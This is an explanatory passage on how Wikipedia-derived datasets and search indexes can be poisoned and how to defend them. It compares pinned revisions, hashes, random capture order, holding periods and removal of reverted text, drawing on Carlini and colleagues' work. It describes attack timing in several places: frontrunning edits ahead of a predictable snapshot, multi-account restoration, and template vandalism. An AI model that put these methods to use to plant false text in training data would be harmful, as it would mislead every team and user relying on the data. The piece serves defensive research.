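Suppose developers copy the article at 18:00 on 9 June. If they pin the current revision, they get 503, which has the wrong year. If they pin either the newest revision that had stayed current for at least a day or the newest one that a reviewer had approved, they get 501.

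People call all of these practices pinning, but all except pinning the current revision also include a rule for choosing the revision, by survival or approval. In this example, that rule kept the wrong year out, not the pinning itself. A survival rule would still accept 1817 if nobody corrected it for long enough, and a reviewer who knew nothing about the lighthouse might approve it.

Several Wikipedias let experienced editors mark revisions as checked, but this approval can mean fairly little. According to an old copy of Wikipedia's page *Flagged revisions/Sighted versions*, German and Polish reviewers only had to make sure that an article was free of obvious vandalism. Russian reviewers also had to look for obviously false statements, libel and copyright violations. The software can also approve a trusted editor's changes automatically if the previous revision was approved, so a second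 person may never have read them. A reviewer would still have to approve edits from a new account, which is a real obstacle to insults and spam, but the reviewer could well miss a wrong year.

Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* describes a recent dataset that records whichever revision of each article was live when the snapshot was taken. The May 2026 edition contains about 10.5 million English and French articles, and each row identifies the revision its text came from. Each row also includes a machine-learning score for how likely editors are to revert that revision, which a developer could use to set risky pages aside. But a score for the latest edit may miss older damage. In the lighthouse article, revision 503 would probably get a low score because it only added a harmless sentence about a cottage, even though its text still included the newcomer's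 wrong year.

### Why pinning alone leaves the gap open

The argument for pinning is that the text was sound when the developers chose it and can't change afterwards, so it will still be sound whenever somebody uses it.

The text mostly can't change, because an ordinary edit creates a new revision and leaves revision 503 as it was. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Document edit history shift* warns that the stored edit history and the datasets derived from it are "not entirely immutable", and that hardly anyone has investigated this, but it gives no example of an old revision's text changing.

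Pinning does not prevent frontrunning, because the attacker only needs the bad text to be current when the developers choose a revision. The pin then keeps that text in the dataset even after the live article is reverted. On 11 June, a developer who downloads the live lighthouse article gets the restored date, 1871, while one who follows the pin to revision 503 gets the planted date, 1817.

Wikipedia's dumps are already pinned in practice, since each is a fixed file of numbered revisions. The estimated 6.5% success rate for well-timed edits therefore already applies to pinned data. Carlini and colleagues list the fixed snapshot, predictable schedules and moderation delays as conditions that make frontrunning feasible.

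Pinning prevents later changes from replacing the chosen text. If a vandal damages the lighthouse article on 12 June, nobody who uses revision 501 or 503 gets the new damage. The benefit is large when somebody else can change the contents of an address at will, as in split-view poisoning.

Pinning mostly changes how ordinary vandalism is spread across the teams that use an article. Suppose an article is damaged 1% of the time and 100 teams use it. If each team downloads the live article at a random moment, one team on average gets a damaged copy. If they all use one revision pinned at a random moment, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 get the damage and a 99% chance that none do.

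A shared pin is a more valuable target for an attacker who can predict when the developers will set it, because one successful edit reaches all 100 teams. But it gives the attacker only one chance, whereas separate downloads give a new one each time.

### Hashes and the Conceptual Captions images

Carlini and colleagues recommend hashes as a defence against split-view poisoning. They tested how well old hashes work on Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. Its makers distributed a list of web addresses instead of the images. The researchers had the original files from a 2018 download, so they could fetch the same addresses again in 2023 and compare the files.

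| Images in 2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online | 2.9 million |
| Online and identical to the original | 1.1 million |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million |

A user who rejected every image that failed the hash check would have lost two-thirds of the dataset. Most of the changes were probably harmless, since resizing, cropping or re-encoding a photograph changes its hash. When the researchers looked for domains that somebody had bought to swap the images, the closest they found in this dataset was a domain reseller serving advertisements.

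A perceptual hash stays the same or nearly the same after small visual changes. Using one would keep more of the harmless images, but an attacker could craft a poisoned image to match the hash.

Wiki revisions suffer much less from this because a revision number identifies one saved text, whereas the owner of an image's web address can put a new file there at any time. If somebody corrects the lighthouse article a hundred times, each correction gets a new number, and the hash of revision 503's text still matches. On a wiki, a hash is therefore mainly useful for catching a faulty download, a wrong number in the list, or tampering by whoever passed the copy on.

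A hash protects only the material it covers. LAION-5B, a list of five billion captioned images, came with hashes of the captions and web addresses but not of the images. Users also have to check the hashes. Two older datasets of faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

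Even a perfect hash check wouldn't catch the wrong year in the lighthouse example. Developers who pinned revision 503 computed the hash from text that already included 1817, so every later check would show only that the text hadn't changed since then.

### Checking a pinned revision afterwards

Pinning makes it possible to find out later whether a dataset contains text that editors have since rejected. Without a revision number or a hash, a user may not know which version of a page they have. A user who knows that the lighthouse text came from revision 503 can check it as follows:

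1. Find revision 503 in the page's history and list the revisions on either side of it.
2. Compare the hash of each later revision with the hashes of the revisions before 503. Revision 504 has the same hash as 501.
3. Conclude that revision 504 undid everything between the two, including 503.
4. Compare the texts of 503 and 504. They differ in the opening year and the sentence about the cottage, so a person has to decide which of these was the problem.

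The user needs to check the pinned revision's text as well as its status. Suppose the patroller had undone only the newcomer's edit and kept the sentence about the cottage. Revision 504 would then match no earlier version, and the history would mark 502, but not 503, as reverted. A user who looked up only 503 would find nothing wrong, so a full check also has to look for reverts of earlier edits whose text was still on the page at 503.

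The check can also raise false alarms. If a vandal blanks a page, an editor repairs it, and the vandal blanks it again, the two blank versions match, so a program that compares hashes would mark the editor's repair as reverted.

Existing tools do part of this work. The main program in Community Data Science Collective's *mediawiki_dump_tools* (2026) turns a full-history dump into a table with one row per revision, including whether that revision was part of a revert. Wikimedia's monthly history file marks reverts by matching text. Since 2020, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, users have also been able to find reverts in that file by the software's own "reverted" tag. Using both methods would catch more cases than using either alone.

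Wikimedia's engineers have also been adding revert details to their live feed of page changes. Wikimedia Phabricator's *mediawiki.page_change.v1 event* describes a test in which the entry for a revert listed the revision it restored and the oldest and newest revisions it undid. For the lighthouse article, those would be 501, 502 and 503, so a user could see that the pinned revision was among those undone. A developer warned, but had not confirmed, that the software looks back only 15 revisions when an editor reverts by hand.

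Any check based on matching text needs old revisions as well as recent ones. The patroller reverted the wrong year within 23 hours by restoring a text from three months earlier, so a program that had loaded only the past two days of edits would have missed the match. *spike_T426469_revert_window.md* (xcollazo, 2026), a set of database queries posted by a Wikimedia engineer, covers 174,012 English Wikipedia edits from one day in March 2026. A search that went back 48 hours found that 3,491 of them restored an earlier text, compared with 8,931 when the search covered the whole history.

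The timing of the check matters too. The same queries counted how long it took for editors and bots to undo 467 million revisions across all of Wikimedia's wikis:

| Time since the edit | Share of eventual reverts already made |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 55% |
| 7 days | 62% |
| 30 days | 70% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| 1 year | 87% |

These reverts are much slower than those Carlini and colleagues measured on English Wikipedia, where 90% came within a day. The larger count includes every match with an earlier text, whether or not anyone was repairing damage. On Chinese Wiktionary, for example, 96% of the reverted revisions were undone in a later calendar month, which looks more like bot housekeeping than a response to vandals. The table therefore probably overstates how long damage takes to repair, but it is good evidence that a single check one week after pinning isn't enough. A check at any later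 date would still miss errors that no editor had noticed by then.

### Old text with new templates

A pinned revision can look different from one year to the next even though its stored text hasn't changed. Many articles use templates, which are reusable blocks of text or layout stored on separate pages. The article's source contains an instruction to insert the template, and MediaWiki fills in the contents when somebody opens the page. It uses the current versions of templates and images, even if the reader has asked for an old revision of the article.

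In 2012, a reader who opened a June 2004 revision of "President of the United States" saw a timeline with Barack Obama taking office in 2009, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Old version of articles should transclude the version of the templates*. The timeline was a template that editors had kept up to date. Another user, netvirus, pointed out that if editors renamed a template and created an unrelated one under the old name, the new one would appear in old revisions of articles that had used the original.

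This gives vandals a way around the pin. If a developer pins the lighthouse article to revision 501 but downloads the finished web page a year later, the copy will include any vandalism in the article's templates at that moment. Vandalising a single template could affect thousands of pinned articles. Many wikis restrict who can edit templates, so this is harder than vandalising an ordinary article, but it can happen. In September 2024, an engineer changed a setting on Russian Wikipedia after vandalised templates had appeared on its main page, at least for some editors. The community had set that page to show only approved text, but the software was still inserting the current versions of templates, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Future of flaggedtemplates feature* records.

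That discussion also concerns a change in what approval covers. Approved pages used to keep the template versions that the reviewer saw. Tracking those versions put a heavy load on the databases and contributed to an outage in March 2024 that took all of Wikimedia's wikis offline for 23 minutes. Engineers then changed the software to use the newest approved version of each template. One editor objected that previously, "if I approved a page, I approved what I saw", which might no longer be true. An engineer replied that the difference was so subtle that several people in the discussion had confused the two behaviors. The difference probably is too subtle to matter to most readers, but a dataset meant to contain exactly what a reviewer approved would have to fix the template versions too.

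In *WikiHist.html*, Mitrevski, Piccardi and West (2020) did something close to this for the whole history of English Wikipedia. They modified MediaWiki to render each article revision with the newest version of each template that was older than that revision. Converting 580 million revisions into web pages this way took four large servers 42 days. Where editors had deleted a template, the output contained raw code or an error message instead.

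Mitrevski and colleagues also counted links to measure how much of an article comes from outside its own source text. On 1 January 2019, the finished English articles contained 475 million links to other articles, only 36% of which were in the source. Most of the rest came from summary boxes and lists of related articles, so the share of missing prose must be much smaller. They accept the source text as good enough for training language models on a large sample of writing. Content from outside the source text is a bigger problem for a search index built from finished pages, where somebody may ask about a fact in a summary box.

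Developers can keep later template changes out of a dataset by storing and hashing the rendered page at the time of capture. The stored page would still include any template damage live at that moment.

### Revisions that disappear

Administrators can hide a revision or delete a whole page, and fixing a dataset to a named revision doesn't override either decision. According to the documentation for GeoGebra, a mathematics program whose help site also runs on MediaWiki, anyone without special rights who opens a hidden revision by its number gets an error message that the revision is no longer in the public archives. Mitrevski and colleagues note that when administrators delete a page, its entire history disappears from later dumps.

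The effect of fixing revisions depends on how the developers distribute the dataset. If they publish only revision numbers and administrators later delete an invented article, anyone who then tries to download it gets an error instead of the text. That protects later users from the invented article, but two people who use the same list in different years can end up with different datasets.

If the developers publish the text itself, everyone gets the same dataset, including the removed material. This is a serious drawback when administrators hid the revision for a good reason, as they did with the senators' home addresses in 2018. A hash can still prove that the copy is accurate, but accuracy doesn't justify continuing to distribute it.

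A pinned revision that has gone missing is also a warning sign for anyone checking a dataset, because a search for reverts misses deleted hoaxes. A missing revision doesn't prove the text was false, since administrators also delete pages for copyright problems or because the subject is too minor.

### Pinned datasets in use for years

Carlini and colleagues studied how often people still download old image datasets by buying expired domains that appeared in several of them and counting the requests for files from August 2022 onwards. They estimated at least 29 downloads a month for Conceptual Captions, then more than four years old, and at least seven for FaceScrub, which dated from 2014. If people still downloaded a pinned wiki dataset at similar rates, its makers would have to publish a corrected edition to keep 1817 from new users.

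A user can check an old pin for as long as the page's history is public. Wikimedia keeps only the latest two editions of its monthly history file, but each covers everything since 2001, so this month's file is enough to check a five-year-old pin. Repeating someone else's check from three years ago is harder, because the old file is gone and the records may have changed. An auditor who wants others to be able to reproduce the result has to save the relevant part of the history.

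Pinned text also goes out of date, even if nobody has damaged it. Wikimedia Enterprise says a snapshot is usually fine for the main training of a language model, but that a system answering people's questions needs current information. It has an interest in saying this because it sells access to fresher data, but the point is sound for a search index. The index's operator has to update the pins to newer revisions regularly, and each update risks pinning damaged text.

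## Waiting, random order and removal of reverted text

Frontrunning works because outsiders can estimate when the export program will reach a page, and because the copy keeps whatever text is on the page at that moment. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikimedia could copy pages in a random order, so that nobody can predict when a page will be copied, or hold each copy back for a while and add editors' repairs before releasing it. The operator of a search index can also keep correcting the copy after release.

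### Copying pages in random order

In 2022 the export program read English Wikipedia in order of page number, at a steady pace. If it shuffled the pages before each run, outsiders would know the day it would copy a given article but not the hour. Text that stayed live for two hours of a 24-hour run would have about a one-in-twelve chance of being copied.

Carlini and colleagues put this into a formula. If editors take Δ hours to revert a bad edit and the run lasts W hours, random order protects this share of articles:

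1 − Δ/W = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896

They give the result as 89.5%, using their average of 2.5 hours for Δ.

The formula treats every bad edit as though it lasted exactly 2.5 hours. Real lifetimes have a long tail, and a plain average of them is the wrong input. Suppose nine bad edits last five minutes each and one lasts 30 days. Their mean lifetime is about 72 hours, so the formula gives a protected share of minus 200%. But the long edit can't fill more than the 24 hours of the run. Capping each lifetime at 24 hours lowers the mean to about 2.5 hours and raises the protected share to about 90%.

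With that cap, the smooth version of the English survival curve gives a mean lifetime of about four hours, so random order would protect roughly 83% of articles. The lowest mean lifetime the published points allow, 2.65 hours, would raise that only to 89%.

A longer run helps less than the formula suggests. The formula gives 98.5% for copying spread over a week, but a tenth of bad edits outlast the first day, and nobody has published how long those last on English Wikipedia, so the true share could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. A week-long run would also mix pages from seven different days in one file.

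Randomising the page order does little when the whole snapshot run takes only an hour, so small wikis would also need a longer run. Carlini and colleagues recommend both measures.

The order would also have to change with each run. If the program reused one shuffled list, anyone could work it out from the page histories after the first run, much as the researchers worked out the old order. Live progress reports that named the pages already copied would also help an attacker.

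### Why 10.5% isn't worse than 6.5%

If random order protects 89.5% of articles, it leaves 10.5% exposed, which is more than the 6.5% success rate the same paper estimates for an attack on the existing, predictable order. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that shuffling the pages helps the attacker.

The 10.5% and 6.5% figures can't be compared directly. The 10.5% is a rough average for edits not timed to a particular page, and it assumes they all last 2.5 hours. The 6.5% is a deliberately low bound for timed edits, and nobody has applied the same pessimistic scoring to a shuffled run.

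A fairer comparison uses the same survival curve for both. Suppose an attacker can predict captures well enough that the program always copies the page at a random moment in the hour after the edit. On the smooth English curve, about 40% of the edits would still be live when copied. If the program instead copied the pages at random moments over the next 24 hours, about 17% would still be live.

On these assumptions, random order cuts the attacker's chances by somewhat more than half, a good result for a change that Carlini and colleagues describe as low-overhead. The 89.5% figure does not mean that the attacker's chances fall by about nine-tenths.

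Shuffling makes no difference to ordinary vandalism, because somebody who damages a page at an arbitrary time doesn't know the schedule and loses nothing when it changes.

### Holding the copy back

With a holding period, the program makes a provisional copy of each page and waits. If a trusted editor reverts an edit during the wait, the program makes the same repair in the copy. It releases the file only after the wait ends.

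Carlini and colleagues estimate from their English Wikipedia data that lengthening the window from five minutes to one day raises the share of bad edits that are reverted from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as many survive.

The table follows 1,000 damaging edits, all made moments before the provisional copy. It assumes that the program detects every revert and treats it as valid. The last column shows the results if editors never notice one damaging edit in ten.

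| Holding period | Repaired before release | Still in the released file | Still there if one in ten is never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 minutes | 500 | 500 | 550 |
| 30 minutes | 650 | 350 | 415 |
| 1 hour | 680 | 320 | 388 |
| 1 day | 900 | 100 | 190 |

The first five minutes of waiting remove 500 edits, and the last 23 hours remove 220. Waiting a day cuts the damage tenfold compared with not waiting. The fivefold figure compares a day's wait with a five-minute wait. If editors never find a tenth of the damage, waiting a day instead of five minutes cuts it less than threefold.

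A hold is most effective against last-minute edits, because editors haven't yet had time to revert most of them. If the attacker edits an hour before the copy, only 320 of the 1,000 edits survive to be copied, and these are the ones editors are slow to notice. About 100 would still be there a day later, so the hold removes two-thirds of the copied edits rather than nine-tenths. It probably removes an even smaller share of the ordinary vandalism in a dump, because long-lasting edits are the most likely to be live at any given moment.

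Waiting much longer than a day brings diminishing returns. In xcollazo's count of reverts across all Wikimedia wikis, extending the wait from two days to a week would catch only another 7%, although much of that count is bot housekeeping.

Waiting makes every article a day older when the file comes out. This hardly matters for a monthly dump, but it would for a chatbot answering questions about today's news.

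### Whose repairs count

Suppose the provisional copy correctly lists the bandstand's roof as green at noon on Monday, and the file is due out at noon on Tuesday. If the program accepted everyone's later edits, a prankster could change the roof to purple at 11:59 on Tuesday, and the hold would only have delayed the moment of capture by a day. An attacker could also keep an accurate paragraph out of the file by reverting it.

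Carlini and colleagues therefore say that the program should take later changes only from trusted moderators. Their fivefold figure doesn't account for the reverts this would miss. The survival curve is based on reverts by anyone, including passing readers and new volunteers, so a program that ignored their reverts would catch fewer than 900 of the 1,000 edits after a day. How many fewer depends on whom Wikimedia chose to trust. If it trusted the anti-vandalism bots and everyone with rollback rights, the difference might be small on English Wikipedia.

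A compromise would be to treat an untrusted revert as a warning rather than apply it. The program would set the page aside until a trusted editor had looked at it, or use an older revision that had stood for months. An attacker could still delay a page by reverting it repeatedly, but that is much less serious than planting text in it.

Dataset makers can do all of this without Wikimedia's help by checking a dump's revision numbers for later reverts before they use the text. Wikimedia updates its monthly history file around the end of the month's first week, so a developer who relied only on that file might have to wait several weeks for an edition that covered the days after the dump.

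### Taking reverted text out of an index

A search index is easier to repair than a published file because its operator controls the copy that searches use. The operator stores the page and revision number with every chunk of text and subscribes to a feed of changes to the wiki. When a revert appears in the feed, a program deletes the chunks from the undone revisions and indexes the restored text.

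In the bandstand example, a live feed would have left the index wrong for a few minutes instead of three weeks.

Wikimedia's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, offers a real-time feed and recommends it for keeping an existing collection of text current. According to its *API Changelog*, customers have been able to restart an interrupted stream since June 2024 and download each hour's changes as a separate file since July 2025. Both features help an operator catch up after an outage. Without them, a revert made during the outage could go unnoticed until the next full refresh.

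If an operator copies every change from such a feed as it happens, the index is wrong for about as long as the live page is.

Alternatively, the operator could take in new text once a month but act on reverts at once. A prank that lasts 2.5 hours and comes at a random moment has about a 0.3% chance of being live at the monthly copy. If it is, it has on average another 1.25 hours to live. The expected time for which it contaminates the index is

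0.0034 × 1.25 hours ≈ 15 seconds

compared with 2.5 hours without removal. Even if each removal took an extra hour, the figure would stay under half a minute.

Removal also takes away most of the benefit of good timing. An edit made exactly an hour before a monthly copy would stay, on average, about 234 hours in an index that nobody corrects. With immediate removal, that average falls to about four hours if editors revert everything within a day, or about 74 hours if the slowest tenth of bad edits last the whole month. The drawback is that accurate new information also waits for the monthly copy.

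The volume of late repairs looks manageable. On the median day in xcollazo's figures, editors and bots across all Wikimedia wikis undid 16,022 revisions from earlier months. The number was below about 41,000 on 95% of days, although it reached 1.9 million on one day. Finding old matches is also quick. In the same tests, comparing one day's edits with 1.3 billion earlier English Wikipedia revisions took under 90 seconds on Wikimedia's computers.

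Missed messages are a bigger worry. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* warns that Wikimedia's own event feeds can fail and lose changes. One developer noted that an older change arriving late could overwrite a newer one. In a search index, a late message could restore the purple roof after the repair, unless the program checked which revision was newer.

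The operator would also have to track deletions, because when an administrator deletes an invented article, there may be no revert to act on. Wikimedia's new export system takes in a separate feed that reports when somebody hides a revision, and an outside index would need similar information.

None of this works on a model already trained on the text. In an index, the purple roof is a separate record that a program can find and delete. During training, each passage slightly changes numbers that the model also uses for everything else, and there is no record of which changes came from which sentence. Developers can remove the passage from the dataset before they train their next model, but to be sure of removing its effect from the current one, they would have to retrain it without the passage.

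Nor can the operator of an index usually delete the purple roof from cached answers or an agent's saved notes.

### Many accounts, quiet pages and small languages

The 89.5% figure for random order assumes that the attacker doesn't use several accounts to restore the text after each revert. Under random order, the chance of capture depends on the total time the text is live during the run. If patrollers removed a sentence after five minutes and another account restored it five minutes later, and this continued throughout the run, the sentence would be live half the time and have a 50% chance of capture. Administrators would normally protect the page long before the run ended. In the 2018 episode with Siri, three accounts repeatedly restored an image for about two hours, which would have given it at most a 9% chance of capture in a 24-hour run in random order.

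A holding period handles repeated edits better. Once a trusted editor has reverted the sentence, later attempts to restore it don't count, because they come from untrusted accounts. A program that removes reverted text must also ignore reverts by untrusted accounts, or a vandal could get the correct version deleted by undoing a patroller's repair.

On a little-watched page, a bad edit may easily last a month. It would then be live throughout a 24-hour run, so copying pages in random order would make no difference, and a one-day wait would almost certainly end before anyone noticed the edit. Of the three measures, only removing reverted text still helps when the repair comes late. The false biography of John Seigenthaler stayed on Wikipedia for about four months, far longer than any reasonable wait, and on other websites for three more weeks. Prompt removal would have spared him most of those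 three weeks.

The hold could end after an article has received a certain amount of attention instead of after a fixed time. A busy article might be released after a day, while an article about a village would wait until an experienced editor had checked it, which in some cases would take a very long time.

Wikipedias in smaller languages have fewer people to do that checking, so a hold that relies on trusted editors works less well there. Wikimedia's automatic revert-risk scores may help, because they are available in most Wikipedia languages, according to *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, a post by Wikimedia Enterprise. A developer could hold back high-scoring revisions for longer, although a plausible falsehood may well score low.

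All three defences fail against subtle text that nobody ever reverts. Waiting longer doesn't help, and a removal program has no revert to detect.

For the wider web, where pages have no public record of reverts and no trusted editors, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting material only if it appears on many different sites. That would be awkward to apply to wiki text because other sites copy Wikipedia, so a false sentence from a single source might appear on many sites.

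### Has anyone adopted these defences?

Carlini and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of the datasets they studied. Six of those datasets now come with image hashes: LAION-400M, three parts of LAION-5B and two Conceptual Captions collections. The hashes protect against split-view poisoning but not frontrunning.

The researchers also sent Wikimedia their proposals for random order and a holding period, but there is no public sign that it has adopted either. The discussion of the January 2026 change on Wikimedia Phabricator describes the new files as "more stable", and an earlier planning page says that the new system would let Wikimedia guarantee a level of service. Neither mentions poisoning. Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues*, a list of known faults in the new data, covers duplicate rows, badly formatted titles and similar problems.

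The new system may still have made capture times harder to predict as a side effect. Its engineers want a complete copy of every revision, so the full-history files keep reverted text on purpose.

An older Wikimedia service appears to have a holding period. It publishes experimental files of the revisions added since the last run, and the newest revision in each file dates from 12 hours before the run began. Wikimedia gives no reason for the gap. It could protect the files if administrators use the time to delete or hide the worst material, but the files contain every new revision, including those that have been reverted. If a bad edit comes just before the cut-off and its revert just after, the file contains the edit but not the revert.

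Wikimedia Enterprise gives its customers tools to hold back new edits but does not hold them back itself. Since May 2024 it has supplied the revert-risk score and a flag for articles about major breaking news, which editors are likely to change again soon. Its changelog up to October 2026 lists no waiting period. AI developers may well delay or filter wiki text privately, since few describe their data preparation in enough detail to show this.

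### Keeping new articles out of search engines

English Wikipedia keeps some pages out of search engines. According to a copy of the discussion on Wikipedia, its volunteers discussed the risk of defamation or copied text in new articles in 2012 and agreed to keep each one out of search results until a reviewer had checked it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Unreviewed new articles on English Wikipedia should be marked as noindex* (2016) records that the restriction came into use in October 2016, after a bug had kept it switched off.

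The software adds a "noindex" tag to an unreviewed article's code as a request that search engines not list the article. In a test, Wikipedia's own search found such a page but Google didn't. The software removes the tag once a reviewer approves the article.

This is a holding period that ends with a review, but the tag expires after 90 days even if nobody has read the article. In 2022 reviewers with a backlog of 14,000 articles asked for the 90-day limit to be lifted (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Extend PageTriageMaxAge (noindex) for unpatrolled articles at enwiki*). One said that only around 100 of the about 750 people with reviewing rights did a significant amount of reviewing.

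Several developers objected that a vandal might hide a noindex tag in a template and so remove many established articles from search results. The same fear had led to an earlier rule that editors' own noindex tags work only on articles less than 90 days old. Another objection was that Google may not revisit a page for months after finding the tag, so an approved article could stay out of search results long after its review. Other sites that copy Wikipedia might also strip out the tag and rank above the original. By late 2022 the reviewers had cut the backlog to 142 pages, and the request eventually lapsed.

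The tag applies only to new articles. The purple roof was an edit to an existing article, so search engines could have picked it up at once. Programs can also ignore the tag, and it doesn't keep text out of a dump. Wikimedia Enterprise added a "noindex" field to its article data in 2024, which presumably lets customers leave out tagged pages.

DokuWiki, a separate wiki program, has an anti-spam option that keeps a page out of search engines for a set time after anyone creates or changes it, five days by default, according to its *Configuration Setting* page. At English Wikipedia's rates, editors would by then have reverted more than 90% of the bad edits they ever find. But the setting hides the whole page instead of offering the previous version, and every edit restarts the five days, so a page that people edit twice a week would never become visible to search engines.
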